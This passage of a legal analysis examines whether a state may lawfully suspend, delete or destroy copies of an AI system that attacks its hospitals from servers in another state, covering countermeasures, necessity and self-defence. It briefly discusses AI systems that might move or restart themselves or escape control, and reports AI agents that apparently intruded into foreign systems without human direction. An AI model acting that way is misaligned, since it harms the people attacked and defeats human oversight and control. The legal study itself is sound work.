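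The Commission had bank accounts in mind when it wrote the exception for urgent measures. If A announced that it would freeze B's assets, B could withdraw them the same day, so A may freeze them first and explain later. The problem is worse with AI systems, because whoever controls the copies could move them to another country within minutes of a leak from B's ministry, and a system that nobody controls might move itself. That is a good reason for A to withhold details of the operation, but a weaker reason to tell B nothing, because A wants B's own officials to act.

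Some governments go further than the exception. Wright said in 2018 that Britain did not accept a duty always to give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion, because notice could expose sensitive capabilities. Israel has also denied that the duty is absolute. Britain and Israel are experienced cyber powers, so their view matters for any custom on notice, but a countermeasure would still require a wrong by B.

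### Suspend the copies or delete them?

Countermeasures must be temporary. Article 49 requires the acting state to choose, as far as possible, measures that let it resume its own obligations, and Article 53 requires it to stop as soon as the other state has complied. If the attacks have ended and the dispute is before a court that can bind both states, Article 52 requires the acting state to suspend its measures, provided that the other state takes part in good faith.

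Strictly, A only has to resume respecting B's sovereignty, which it could do after a deletion by logging out. The Commission's commentary partly supports this reading, since it allows that a state can return to compliance even if its countermeasure caused damage that nobody can undo. But it also says that inflicting irreparable damage on the responsible state could amount to punishment, and that a state with several effective options should choose a reversible one.

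Whether deletion is irreparable depends on whether the customer has another copy of the system, which A probably does not know.

Suspension, the measure the sketched server clause would permit, avoids the question. A's operators could save the whole state of each rented machine, including its working memory and logs, stop the AI system from running, and encrypt the saved files where they are. Only A would have the key until B's authorities took charge. Copying the files to A's own servers would better protect them from tampering, but A would then hold a system it does not own, and B might reasonably call that theft.

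A should give the key to B, because B is the state whose compliance A wanted. If B then let the customer restart the system and the attacks resumed, B would be in breach again and A could take new countermeasures. Article 53 therefore requires A to trust B with the decision, rather than restart a dangerous system itself. A may find this hard to accept if it thinks the system is dangerous in anyone's hands.

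Deletion remains defensible if suspension would not work, for example if the system could restart itself from the saved files. The phrase "as far as possible" allows for this. A would have to show that it chose deletion for a technical reason and not just because the command was simpler.

The other two options face stricter limits. Article 50 rules out the missile, and also the shutdown if it amounts to force. A minority of the Tallinn experts would have allowed forcible countermeasures against an unlawful use of force too small to be an armed attack, but most states that have addressed the point reject them. A temporary outage that breaks nothing does not violate the ban on force and, in principle, is easy to reverse. But Article 50 also protects fundamental human rights, and restoring power would not undo the death of a patient whose ambulance never came. The outage would also have to be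 proportionate to A's injury.

### Can an ally act for the injured state?

Suppose A's government has no operators who can enter the machines and asks State C to do it. Delerue separates two arguments that governments often mix up. C might claim a right to act because A, the injured state, asked for help, which he calls a collective countermeasure. Or C might claim a legal interest of its own because B broke an obligation owed to all states, which he calls a third-party countermeasure.

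In the Nicaragua case, the Court held that Nicaragua's alleged support for rebels in neighbouring states could have justified proportionate countermeasures by those neighbours, but not by the United States. Supporters of collective countermeasures answer that the United States had used force and that its allies had not asked for its help. James Crawford, who led the last years of the Commission's work, thought that a request might have changed the result. However, the Court's wording was general, and B's lawyers would cite it first.

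In 2000 the Commission provisionally accepted a version of the idea that states that are not injured may take countermeasures, but withdrew it after several influential states objected strongly. Article 54 now preserves the right of such states to take "lawful measures" but does not settle whether these include countermeasures. Rule 24 of the Tallinn Manual reserves countermeasures for the injured state, but its experts disagreed about whether another state may act on the victim's behalf, or even help the victim to act.

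In May 2019, Estonia reopened the question of whether uninjured states may take countermeasures to support a victim state. President Kersti Kaljulaid said the country was "furthering the position" that they may. Delerue reads her statement as a call for new law, but he reads a 2021 Estonian text as a claim that the right already exists. He found that eleven states had published views on the subject by June 2025.

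| Ground for the ally's action | Accepted by | Open or unclear | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The injured state asked for help | Estonia (2021), Ireland and Costa Rica (2023) | New Zealand (2020), Britain (2022), Denmark (2023) | France (2019), Canada (2022) |
| The wrongdoer broke an obligation owed to all states | Poland (2022), Ireland and Costa Rica (2023), Austria (2024), Colombia (2025) | Britain (2022), Denmark (2023) | None expressly |

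The labels simplify some vague texts. Ireland accepts countermeasures by others "in limited circumstances", mainly for breaches of peremptory norms, and a request alone may not be enough. Britain said only that states may consider how the law could accommodate a victim's call for help. Canada objects that there is too little state practice and *opinio juris* so far, which leaves it free to change its position.

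Delerue concludes that no generally accepted view has emerged. Of the 33 states that had published positions by then, 22 did not discuss the point, and none of the 11 that did is in Africa or Asia. Four more states had published positions by October 2026, too few to change that conclusion even if all four agreed with Estonia.

The practical argument for collective countermeasures is strong. In April and May 2007, three weeks of cyberattacks overloaded the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers, and Estonia blamed Russia. The cyberattacks probably fell far short of an armed attack, so allies could not rely on collective self-defence. A small state in that position has a right to respond but lacks the means to do so. Strasberg and Gherezghiher add that the present law gives victims a reason to call an incident an armed attack so that their allies can join in.

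The UN Charter expressly provides for collective self-defence, but no treaty does the same for collective countermeasures, which weakens the comparison between them. Miles Jackson and Federica Paddeu point out that the ban on force is owed to all states, which helps explain why any state may defend a victim. Most obligations are not owed to all states. Collective countermeasures could also be abused, since a powerful state could present its own operation as help for a weaker one. Crawford noted that critics associate countermeasures with gunboat diplomacy.

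A may be able to avoid the dispute by directing the operation itself, with C's help. Canada accepts that an injured state may receive technical and legal help as long as that state makes the decisions. Under Article 6 of the Articles on State Responsibility, if C places its operators at A's disposal and they exercise A's governmental authority, their conduct counts as A's, so the operation would be A's own countermeasure. A's officials would have to actually choose the target and be able to stop the operation. If C's commanders kept control, the operation would be C's.

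The disagreement also affects plans for joint forces. *Enter Europe's Cyber Deterrence*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes a European Cyber Operations Group whose operations could count as countermeasures. The group might be set up under the European Intervention Initiative, which France started. If the group acted for a member that had been attacked, the other members would be relying on a right that France says does not exist.

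### Could a dangerous AI system breach an obligation owed to all?

Under Article 48, any state may demand that a wrongdoer stop breaching an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, known as an obligation *erga omnes*. The International Law Commission's examples, taken from the Court's 1970 judgment in the Barcelona Traction case, are the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. Article 48 also covers obligations that a group of states has accepted to protect a collective interest, and any member of the group may complain of a breach.

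Strasberg and Gherezghiher would place the hospital case in this category. They argue that the duty to stop attacks from one's territory comes from the ban on aggression, so a host state that breaches this duty wrongs every state. C could then take countermeasures alongside A, subject to four factors: A's consent, the need for outside help, the result sought, and the ordinary conditions for countermeasures.

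This argument stretches the law too far. Aggression is force used by a state, so a private customer's attack on hospital networks does not qualify, however harmful it is. The Corfu Channel judgment based the duty of diligence on respect for other states' rights, and in the hospital case those rights are A's. If every failure of diligence were a wrong against the whole world, more than 190 states could take countermeasures against a government that was slow to shut down a criminal's server. Austria, which accepts third-party countermeasures, says that cyber activities would rarely breach an obligation owed to all.

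Other cases are better candidates for a breach by B. If B's army used an AI system to bring down aircraft in A, that might be aggression, whatever weapon it used. Or suppose a customer in B was using an AI system to develop a biological weapon and B knew. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of such weapons on its territory. Its parties share an interest in that rule, so any of them could plausibly complain under Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility before anyone fell ill. Whether running a design program already counts as development is debatable.

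The Court's climate opinion treated the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system as owed to all states, because they share the atmosphere. That reasoning does not yet extend to containing dangerous AI, because the Court began with an established duty and then asked to whom states owed it. No such duty exists yet for dangerous AI in general, and the scale of a danger does not create one, even if an uncontrolled system could threaten every country. A treaty could create one, at least among its parties. If a ban like the one in the MIRI draft entered into force, a party that allowed forbidden training would probably breach a duty owed to all the others.

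Even then, Article 48 would only let C demand that B stop. Whether C may do more depends on the question that Article 54 leaves open. The state practice that supporters cite is mainly asset freezes, trade restrictions and flight bans against Libya, Syria, Russia and others. Governments took these measures largely within their own jurisdiction, so they give little support for breaking into a computer in another country.

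## Can the plea of necessity justify the action?

A cannot rely on countermeasures if B has done nothing wrong, and after six hours B probably has not. The plea of necessity fits better because it depends on the danger to A, not on anyone's guilt. A does not have to prove that B breached a duty, or establish who rented the chips or whether a person ordered the attacks. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, call the plea "agnostic as to the source of the harm" and argue that governments have overlooked it. They would allow it even where the host state cannot stop private hackers on its territory.

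Under Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the acting state contributed to the situation, or if the obligation it broke excludes necessity, as some rules of the law of war do. In the dispute over the Danube dams, the International Court of Justice said that a state must meet all these conditions and is not the sole judge of whether it has.

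### Which governments accept the plea?

Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the plea to cyber operations. In *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (2023), Henning Lahmann, a law professor at Leiden, found that seven governments had accepted it in that context: France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland.

Norway's position fits the hospital case most closely. Norway says that if a wrongful cyber operation uses infrastructure in a third country, the victim may under certain conditions disrupt or destroy the operation, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. The victim need not attribute the operation to any state. Sweden is more cautious and expects the plea to be available only rarely. The Dutch examples of harm that could justify the plea are a near-total loss of the internet and severe shocks to financial markets, which suggests that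 the harm must be greater than trouble at a few hospitals.

Seven states are a small share of those that have published positions. When the International Law Commission was drafting the article, Britain objected that the plea "would be open to very serious abuse", and some scholars still doubt that it is part of customary law. A's best answer is the Danube judgment, in which the Court held that the conditions reflect custom. But Hungary and Slovakia had already agreed to use the Commission's 1980 draft, so neither gave the Court a reason to examine state practice closely.

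### The *Torrey Canyon*

The example of necessity that lawyers cite most often is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil. On 18 March 1967, the ship ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Salvors failed to refloat it, and the wreck began to break up. Ten days after the grounding, British aircraft started bombing it to burn off the remaining oil. Britain gave no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No state protested. The Commission's commentary on Article 25 uses the episode as an example of necessity.

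The state that disables the servers can cite the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker whose wreck Britain bombed in 1967 because it threatened the British population. Britain did not accuse Liberia of any wrong. But nobody depended on the wreck, and it was not on another state's territory. Britain interfered with Liberia's rights over a ship, which is less serious than operating inside Liberia. In 1969 states negotiated a treaty that lets coastal states act against such casualties on the high seas. They evidently preferred a written rule to relying on necessity, and the acting state and the host state might have agreed on a similar clause for servers.

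### Are the hospitals in grave and imminent peril?

A should easily be able to show that an essential interest is at stake. The Commission did not limit the term to the state's survival, and the Court readily accepted Hungary's concern for its natural environment as an essential interest. Arimatsu and Schmitt count the availability of healthcare among the essential interests of all states, and Germany includes protecting citizens from serious physical harm. A's listing of its hospitals as critical infrastructure does not settle the point, because the test is objective, but it is evidence of how much A relies on them.

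It is less certain that the peril is grave enough. The Tallinn experts thought that the threat must destroy the interest or leave it largely dysfunctional. Hospitals that postpone routine appointments and write prescriptions by hand are still working, though badly. If hospitals across a region are turning emergency patients away, A has a much better case, and it should be collecting evidence of this while it waits for B. Germany would lower the threshold for interests that matter most to a state's basic functioning, and it does not require physical injury. France accepts that a state may plead necessity against an attack below the level of an armed attack, so A can use the plea without first proving that an attack on a computer network is an armed attack.

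The peril is imminent because the attacks are already happening. The Commission's commentary describes necessity as a response to a peril that has not yet occurred, which, read literally, would exclude A. The Tallinn experts and Arimatsu and Schmitt reject that reading, which would let a state prevent harm but not stop harm already under way.

### When the harm is only a forecast

Suppose instead that the copies in B have attacked nobody, but A's scientists fear that the system will escape control and cause a disaster. Hungary was in a comparable position in 1989, when it stopped work on the dams. It argued that the project would ruin the wetlands along the Danube and endanger Budapest's drinking water.

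The International Court of Justice held that neither uncertainty alone, however serious, nor "mere apprehension" is enough to establish a peril. It accepted that a peril far in the future can be imminent if, when the state acts, the evidence shows that it is "certain and inevitable". Hungary could not show this. In June 1989 a committee of its Academy of Sciences had reported that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete.

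Most forecasts of AI harm would fail for the same reason. They are probability estimates on which informed people differ widely, and the Court's test depends on how certain the harm is, not on the expected loss. Suppose one system has a 5% chance of killing a million people and another is almost certain to kill ten. The expected deaths are 50,000 and about ten, but only the second system clearly meets the test. This looks perverse as policy. The argument for it is that otherwise almost any government could justify entering another country's computers with an alarming estimate that nobody could disprove in time.

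According to the Commission's commentary, some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The Tallinn Manual also accepts that a peril can be imminent when the state is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. That would help A if the system was about to copy itself to thousands of machines around the world. But the last-chance argument relaxes only the timing requirement, and A must still show that the harm is coming. Logs of the system probing hospital networks would be much better evidence of this than a survey of experts.

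Advocates of earlier action could appeal to the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Hungary invoked the principle before the Court and lost. In his dissent, the Hungarian judge Géza Herczegh complained that the Court had given ecological considerations "a very modest place" (Herczegh (1997), in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*). He thought it should have ruled on the legal consequences of facts that one side alleged and the other admitted or did not address.

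Environmental law has since moved some way towards his view, and the Court's 2025 climate opinion treats precaution as part of a state's diligence. But that is a reason for a state to control activities within its own jurisdiction, whereas A would be using it to justify acting in B's. An uncertain future harm would then excuse a definite breach. Precaution therefore helps A argue that B should regulate the system, but it gives much less support to a plea of necessity.

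### Is there any other way?

Most pleas fail on the condition that the action be the only way to protect the interest at stake. James Crawford wrote that here "only" means "only". The Court found that Hungary could have protected Budapest's water supply by putting gravel into the river or treating the water, and that the extra cost did not matter. In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the Court was not convinced that the chosen route was the only means of protecting Israel. Its reasoning is very brief, but the reference to the route implies that a state with a real security problem must also justify the particular measure it picks.

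A therefore has to rule out each lawful alternative. Its hospitals can disconnect infected systems and restore backups. Its internet providers can block traffic from the data centre, although this will achieve little if the AI system attacks through hijacked computers elsewhere. A can also phone B's officials and ask the company to suspend the account. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a state must also accept lawful help from others, such as a tool that decrypts its files. A minority thought it only has to consider its own capabilities.

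Lahmann suggests that states prepare a written emergency plan that moves step by step from defensive measures to intrusive ones. A government that followed its plan would get the benefit of the doubt if it later turned out that a milder measure would have worked. He wants to protect governments from being judged in hindsight. No tribunal has adopted the idea, but a plan would be easy for A to prepare and would show that A had considered the alternatives before it acted.

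The condition also limits what A may do once it acts. If suspending the copies would stop the attacks, A cannot plead necessity for erasing them, let alone for shutting down the building. The operation must also have a reasonable prospect of success. If other copies are running in five more countries, disabling those in B might protect the hospitals for only an hour. Arimatsu and Schmitt would ask whether a reasonable state would have acted in the same circumstances, and would not demand certainty. An hour could be worthwhile if the hospitals used it to isolate their networks.

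### What happens to the host state's interests?

The deletion affects one customer. B could argue that its sovereignty is itself an essential interest, but if every intrusion seriously impaired that interest, necessity could never excuse one, and Norway assumes it can. B's argument would be stronger if the AI system also ran B's flood warnings.

The shutdown would fail this condition because it would disable B's ambulance dispatch. A might reply that its own danger is much greater. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the plea as excusing the breach of an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State", which seems to support comparing the two states' dangers. Arimatsu and Schmitt read the article more strictly. Once a measure seriously impairs an essential interest of B, A cannot rely on the plea, even if the threat to A is far worse, and they would resolve doubts against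 the acting state. The strict reading is closer to the text and fairer to B, which may have had no part in the attacks. A might be able to defend a short outage if it knew that the dispatchers had a working backup.

### Did the acting state help to cause the danger?

The Court also held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the other conditions had been met, because it had helped to bring the situation about "by act or omission". Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, later asked for the work to be slowed and then sped up, and stopped work three months after that. The Commission bars the plea on this ground only if the state's contribution was substantial rather than incidental.

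The outcome can depend heavily on how a tribunal applies these conditions, as it did in the arbitrations that followed Argentina's economic collapse in 2001. Argentina had promised foreign investors in its gas companies that it would calculate tariffs in dollars, and it broke the promise during the crisis. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal rejected the plea because it found that the government's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another tribunal excused Argentina for about 17 months. It found that the investors had not proved that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and that an economic recovery package was the only possible response, even if the government could have designed it differently.

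A third tribunal, in the Sempra case (2007), rejected the plea because there are "always many approaches" to an economic crisis. A review committee annulled that award in 2010 because the tribunal had failed to apply an emergency clause in the investment treaty. The LG&E tribunal had relied mainly on the same clause and used Article 25 as support, so its award is weak authority for the plea itself. Lahmann adds that a cyber incident usually has a single source, which makes it easier to judge whether one measure was the only way to stop it.

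In the hospital case, A may have contributed to the emergency by neglecting its hospitals' security, which could affect its plea. The Tallinn experts thought that merely failing to protect one's networks does not bar the plea. Lahmann thinks it does if the neglect is complete and has caused the emergency, because states have repeatedly agreed since 2004 that they should protect critical infrastructure. He would also require the state to be at fault, so that poorer states do not lose the plea because they could not fund that protection.

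Alternatively, a company in A may have built or released the AI system. The company's conduct is not automatically A's, so A has not necessarily contributed. But the Court counted omissions as contributions, so a failure to regulate might count. If A's army developed the system, A's plea would almost certainly fail. If A paid for the development and exempted the company from safety testing, B would have a strong argument that A contributed. If A had reasonable rules and the company hid a defect, A's contribution would look incidental. Cases in between are hard to classify, partly because investment tribunals disagree about whether contribution requires fault and the Commission's commentary does not mention fault.

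If causation is enough, the clause could deny the plea to most states where such systems originate. The United States has one of the world's most capable cyber forces, so it is among the states best able to carry out the deletion, but it is also among the most exposed to this objection because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. After the incidents of 2026, a government that still left safety testing and incident reports to the companies would find it difficult to argue that its omission was incidental.

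### Can necessity excuse force?

Article 26 allows no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart. Lawyers disagree about how much of the ban on force is peremptory. The Commission's commentary lists the ban on aggression as peremptory. Arimatsu and Schmitt think that the wider ban cannot be, because states may lawfully use force in self-defence, with consent or with the Security Council's authority. On their view, Article 26 rules out necessity as an excuse for aggression, but not for every minor use of force.

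The commentary on Article 25 also says that the plea is not meant for conduct that the primary rules already regulate, and it mentions force in particular. The UN Charter has its own exceptions to the ban on force, and a general excuse would add one that the Charter's drafters did not include. The commentary leaves open whether states may use force without the Security Council's approval to stop atrocities. Yugoslavia sued Belgium over NATO's bombing campaign, and one of Belgium's arguments in May 1999 was that necessity justified breaking a rule to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe in Kosovo. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2004 for lack of jurisdiction and never ruled on the argument.

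In *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity*, Jure Vidmar of Maastricht would accept the plea for force against private attackers in a state that is unable to stop them. He compares it with speeding on the way to a hospital. The law could permit emergency drivers to speed, or it could keep the limit and decline to punish them. In his view, necessity works in the second way, so the force stays unlawful but the state that used it may escape responsibility. He argues that calling the same act self-defence would mean blaming the host state for an attack it tried to prevent. Gabriella Blum and John Goldberg of Harvard also use necessity to explain force in such states, by analogy with private law.

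Vidmar's historical example is the *Caroline*, a steamer that supplied rebels against British rule in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed into American waters at night and destroyed the ship. Lawyers usually cite the incident as self-defence, but Vidmar and the Commission's commentary both treat it as a plea of necessity, made when the law on force was quite different. That difference weakens the precedent, since the Charter's ban on force came more than a century later.

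His approach has the advantage of recognising that B's rights have been violated. It also implies that B could lawfully shoot down A's missile, because the missile would still be unlawful. But states have given it little support, and the French, Dutch and Australian positions on force are incompatible with it. The Tallinn experts were divided, and those in favour worried that a victim might otherwise have no remedy when an attack by private actors falls short of an armed attack.

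The dispute does not decide the hospital case, because the missile fails the other conditions anyway. A could use the deletion instead, which is less harmful, and the missile would destroy the ambulance dispatch. The dispute would be decisive if the AI system had a building to itself and A could stop it only by burning out the chips. A could then argue, with some justification, that it was doing what Britain did to the *Torrey Canyon*. Under current law, A would probably still lose unless it could show self-defence.

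### May another state help?

Whether necessity makes an act lawful or merely excuses it also affects A's allies. Lahmann imagines malware that is about to burst a Norwegian gas pipeline. Norway traces it to a server near Moscow but lacks the code to break in, which the United States already has. He thinks only a state facing the emergency should be able to plead necessity, so the United States could not destroy the server on Norway's behalf.

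A's allies could perhaps hand over the code. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that helps another is responsible only if the act it helps with is wrongful, and a successful plea of necessity removes the wrongfulness. Lahmann thinks the text is hard to read any other way, though he sees good arguments against this reading. If necessity is only a personal excuse, as Vidmar believes, it would not protect the helper. The rule also gives allies an odd incentive to know little, because a helper is responsible only if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful. An ally is therefore safer if A tells it little, provided that it does not deliberately avoid finding out.

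### Who pays for the damage?

A successful plea would not settle whether A must pay for the damage, and the commentary on Article 27 leaves the terms to the states concerned. Hungary told the International Court of Justice that it would owe its partner compensation even if its plea succeeded. The tribunals in the Argentine cases again disagreed. The CMS tribunal thought the plea would not have removed the duty to compensate, while the LG&E tribunal left the investors to bear their losses for the 17 months.

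The case for payment is stronger under necessity than after a countermeasure, because B may have done nothing wrong and A is protecting its hospitals by imposing losses on others. A should expect to pay the data centre for lost rent and for the work of checking its machines. A need not pay a customer who ordered the attacks. A claim from a customer who lost control of the system through no fault of their own would be more difficult. If A suspended the copies and preserved them, that customer has lost some days of service. If A erased the only copy, the claim could include the cost of training the system again.

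## Can self-defence reach an attacker that is not a state?

Self-defence is probably A's only ground for using force without B's consent. Even if the attacks on A's hospitals are grave enough to count as an armed attack, because patients have died across a whole region, B can object that its government attacked nobody. Lawyers disagree about whether a private group can carry out an armed attack, and whether the victim may then use force in a state that had no part in it.

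If self-defence can be lawful against an attacker that is not a state, it could also excuse the deletion, even if that intrusion violates B's sovereignty. Under Article 21 of the Articles on State Responsibility, lawful self-defence excuses lesser breaches as well as force.

### Article 51 and the International Court of Justice

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right" of states to defend themselves, alone or together, when a UN member suffers an armed attack. It does not specify who the attacker must be, and lawyers who would include private attackers rely on that gap. Their opponents reply that Article 51 is an exception to a ban on force between states, so it should not extend to force by anyone else. Arimatsu (2013), in *The Law of State Responsibility in Relation to Border Crossings*, suggests that the drafters probably assumed that any attack large enough to count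 as an armed attack would involve a state. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 challenged that assumption.

Arimatsu distinguishes three views. On the traditional view, the victim may use force only if a state sent the attackers or was substantially involved in what they did. A looser view also allows force against a state that gives the attackers sanctuary. On the widest view, the attackers need no link to any state, and the host state cannot object if force on its territory is necessary.

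The Court has leaned towards the traditional view without fully committing to it. In its 2004 advisory opinion, it considered Israel's argument that its wall in the occupied Palestinian territory was protection against attacks. The Court said that Article 51 covers an "armed attack by one State against another State" and noted that Israel did not blame a foreign state for the attacks. But it also relied on the threat coming from territory under Israel's control, so the opinion is weaker authority for a case like A's than the quoted words suggest.

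A year later, in *Congo v. Uganda*, the Court did not attribute the rebels' attacks to Congo, and said it therefore did not need to decide whether, and on what conditions, a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Two judges thought it should have decided. Pieter Kooijmans thought it unreasonable to deny a state self-defence "merely because there is no attacker State" when the attacks come from an area with almost no government authority and their scale and effects would make them armed attacks had a state carried them out. Bruno Simma agreed, and thought the Court should urgently reconsider its restrictive reading in light of what states had done since 2001.

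The judges had eastern Congo in mind, where the government had lost control. State B has a working government, and its police could enter the data centre. Even if the Court adopted Kooijmans's opinion, State A would therefore have to extend it to cover a state that controls its territory.

### What states have done since 2001

The day after the September 2001 attacks, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in Resolution 1368, without finding any state responsible. NATO's members invoked their collective defence clause for the first time. These responses are the best evidence for the wider views, and a majority of the Tallinn Manual's experts concluded from such practice that a private group can launch an armed attack by cyber means. But when the United States reported its operations in Afghanistan to the Council that October, it also blamed the Taliban government for letting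 al-Qaeda use the country as a base, which fits the sanctuary view at least as well as the widest one.

Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a victim state may use force against private attackers in another country if that country's government will not or cannot stop them, even if it never gave them sanctuary. It is barely controversial that the victim may not use force if the host state is ready to end the attack itself, because force in self-defence must be necessary. The dispute is over whether the host's failure to stop the attack is enough to make the victim's force lawful.

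Governments used similar arguments long before 2001. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* cites South Africa's operations in Zambia in 1980, Israel's in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey's in Iraq in 1996. The South African example gives the doctrine little support, because the Security Council condemned the attacks on Zambia the day after South Africa sent its letter justifying them.

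The war against Islamic State in Syria made the doctrine prominent. On 23 September 2014 the United States wrote to the Council that states must be able to defend themselves when the host government is "unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory for such attacks". Canada, Turkey and Australia used nearly the same words in 2015. Germany and Belgium were more careful, and relied on the Syrian government's loss of control over the area from which the group operated. Syria protested that these states were distorting Article 51.

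*The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022) counts at least ten countries that openly endorse the doctrine, including Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United States and Russia, though Russia has since backed away. It lists France, Belgium, Iran and South Africa as states that have followed the doctrine without endorsing it. France has since narrowed its position, and now describes Islamic State as a "quasi-State" and its own Syrian operations as an exceptional case.

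Other governments reject the doctrine. Brazil told the UN in 2021 that only an armed attack by a state, or one attributable to a state, triggers self-defence. Mexico has warned that letters like those on Syria could widen the exceptions to the ban on force without states' agreement. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, declared at its 2016 summit that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted".

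Most governments have said nothing specific about the doctrine, which is weak evidence that they accept it, though supporters sometimes count it as acceptance. A state's silence helps to make customary law only when the state was able to react and the situation called for a reaction. Many governments were glad to see Islamic State bombed and had no reason to dispute the letters making the legal case for it, and some lack the staff to follow such letters. But not all 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement are firm opponents of the doctrine either. Iran and South Africa belong to the movement, and both are on Blum and Goldberg's list of states that have acted on the doctrine.

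Two cases from 2025 are closer to the hospital case, because the host government was in control. In April, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India waited two weeks, said that Pakistan had taken no visible action against militants on its territory, and struck what it called terrorist infrastructure there. Pakistan denied involvement and claimed its own right of self-defence. In September, Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha. All fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, agreed to a statement condemning the strikes and supporting Qatar's sovereignty, though it did not name Israel. Qatar was mediating in the Gaza war, which partly explains the reaction. Still, if A bombed a data centre in the capital of a functioning state, it should expect a response closer to the one after Doha than to the one after strikes in Syria.

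### The servers in Turkey

The closest published analogue to the hospital case is a scenario in *The Geography of Cyber Conflict* (2013) by the law professor Ashley Deeks. A cyberattack makes the command centre of Israel's air force send false coordinates to its aircraft, and two jets crash into the Mediterranean. Israel is highly confident that the attack comes from several servers in Turkey. The code bears the digital fingerprints of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, which Israel knows has spent years trying to carry out such an attack. Israel can disable the servers and believes that nothing else will stop the attack.

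Deeks assumes that a private group can commit an armed attack and that damaging a server in Turkey would engage the ban on force. On those assumptions, she argues, Israel must apply the unwilling or unable test before it touches the servers. She draws five requirements from historical practice:

- Israel should prefer Turkey's consent or cooperation to acting alone.
- It should ask Turkey to end the attack, share the relevant intelligence and allow adequate time for an answer.
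- It must reasonably assess Turkey's technical capacity and control.
- It must judge Turkey's proposed plan objectively, and accept it if a reasonable state would expect it to work.
- It should consider how Turkey has dealt with earlier threats from its territory.

Deeks accepts an exception to the duty to ask. Israel may act without asking Turkey if it believes that Turkey is colluding with the attackers or will tip them off, because attackers who learn of the plan can quickly reroute through another country. The United States gave a similar reason for not telling Pakistan before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house. Deeks also warns that too generous an exception would let security override sovereignty whenever the victim had a suspicion.

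Her requirements are harder to meet in practice than in theory. Israel may not want to explain how it traced the attack, and Turkey may not want to reveal how it would stop it. A state that acts in secret can also deny everything, so it has less reason to ask than a state sending aircraft. Article 51 modestly discourages this secrecy by requiring a state to report its self-defence to the Security Council immediately. In the Nicaragua case, the Court treated a failure to report as a sign that a state might not itself have believed it was acting in self-defence.

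### Is the host state unwilling or unable?

A has done part of what Deeks requires by asking B to step in, and six hours have passed. Deeks does not say how much time is enough, but she notes that a government will know almost at once whether a measure against a cyberattack has worked. In her view, that is a reason to let the host try first, unless the attack is so serious that there is no time for trial and error. A could argue that this attack is that serious because patients are dying. But A has no plan from B to assess and does not know whether anyone has read the request, so it has no evidence that B is unwilling. It would be rash to infer unwillingness from B's silence before trying a second office.

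The exception for tip-offs does not help A much. A does not know who rented the chips, so it has little basis for saying that B's officials would warn them.

A host state's inability to stop an attack is harder to show than it may seem. Deeks ties inability to the skill of the host's cyber specialists, and Terranova, a law student writing in 2023, predicted that poor countries would often be unable to stop private groups that use AI as a weapon. She therefore proposes dropping "unable" from the doctrine, so that governments without the technology keep their protection against foreign force. Her concern is fair where the attack passes through thousands of hijacked machines. But when the copies run in one known building, B needs only an official with the authority to have the servers switched off. Most governments could do that, and one that could not would usually have lost control of the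 area, as Syria had.

Suppose B finally replies and proposes to cut power to the whole building, while A could remove the copies without affecting anyone else. In a similar example, Deeks thinks the victim would have at least a credible argument that the host was "unable" to deal with the threat responsibly. That argument seems weak in the hospital case, because the ambulance service at risk is B's own and B is entitled to decide what its residents should bear. The argument would be stronger if the outage also cut off hospitals in a third country.

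Deeks adds that the United States gains from a rule that makes other states ask before they disable American servers, because it was already a major source of cyberattacks in 2013. Her point is stronger now that OpenAI's agents have broken into systems in Germany and Australia. Nobody has suggested that either intrusion came near an armed attack, but if a worse one followed, the victim state could invoke any lenient standard that Washington had set for itself.

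### An attack that nobody ordered

In Deeks's example, Hezbollah is the attacker and the servers are its tools, but the copies in B may have no one behind them. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said after the July 2026 intrusion that the agent seemed to have acted without any human starting or directing it. But its chief executive talked of having caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. So a victim can be wrong about who is behind an attack even after studying it.

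Alpert's *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* treats the Australian case as the first to raise the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on Future of Citizenship, a blog on AI and citizenship law, asks how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. The established sources on self-defence all assume human attackers, so most of what follows is inference.

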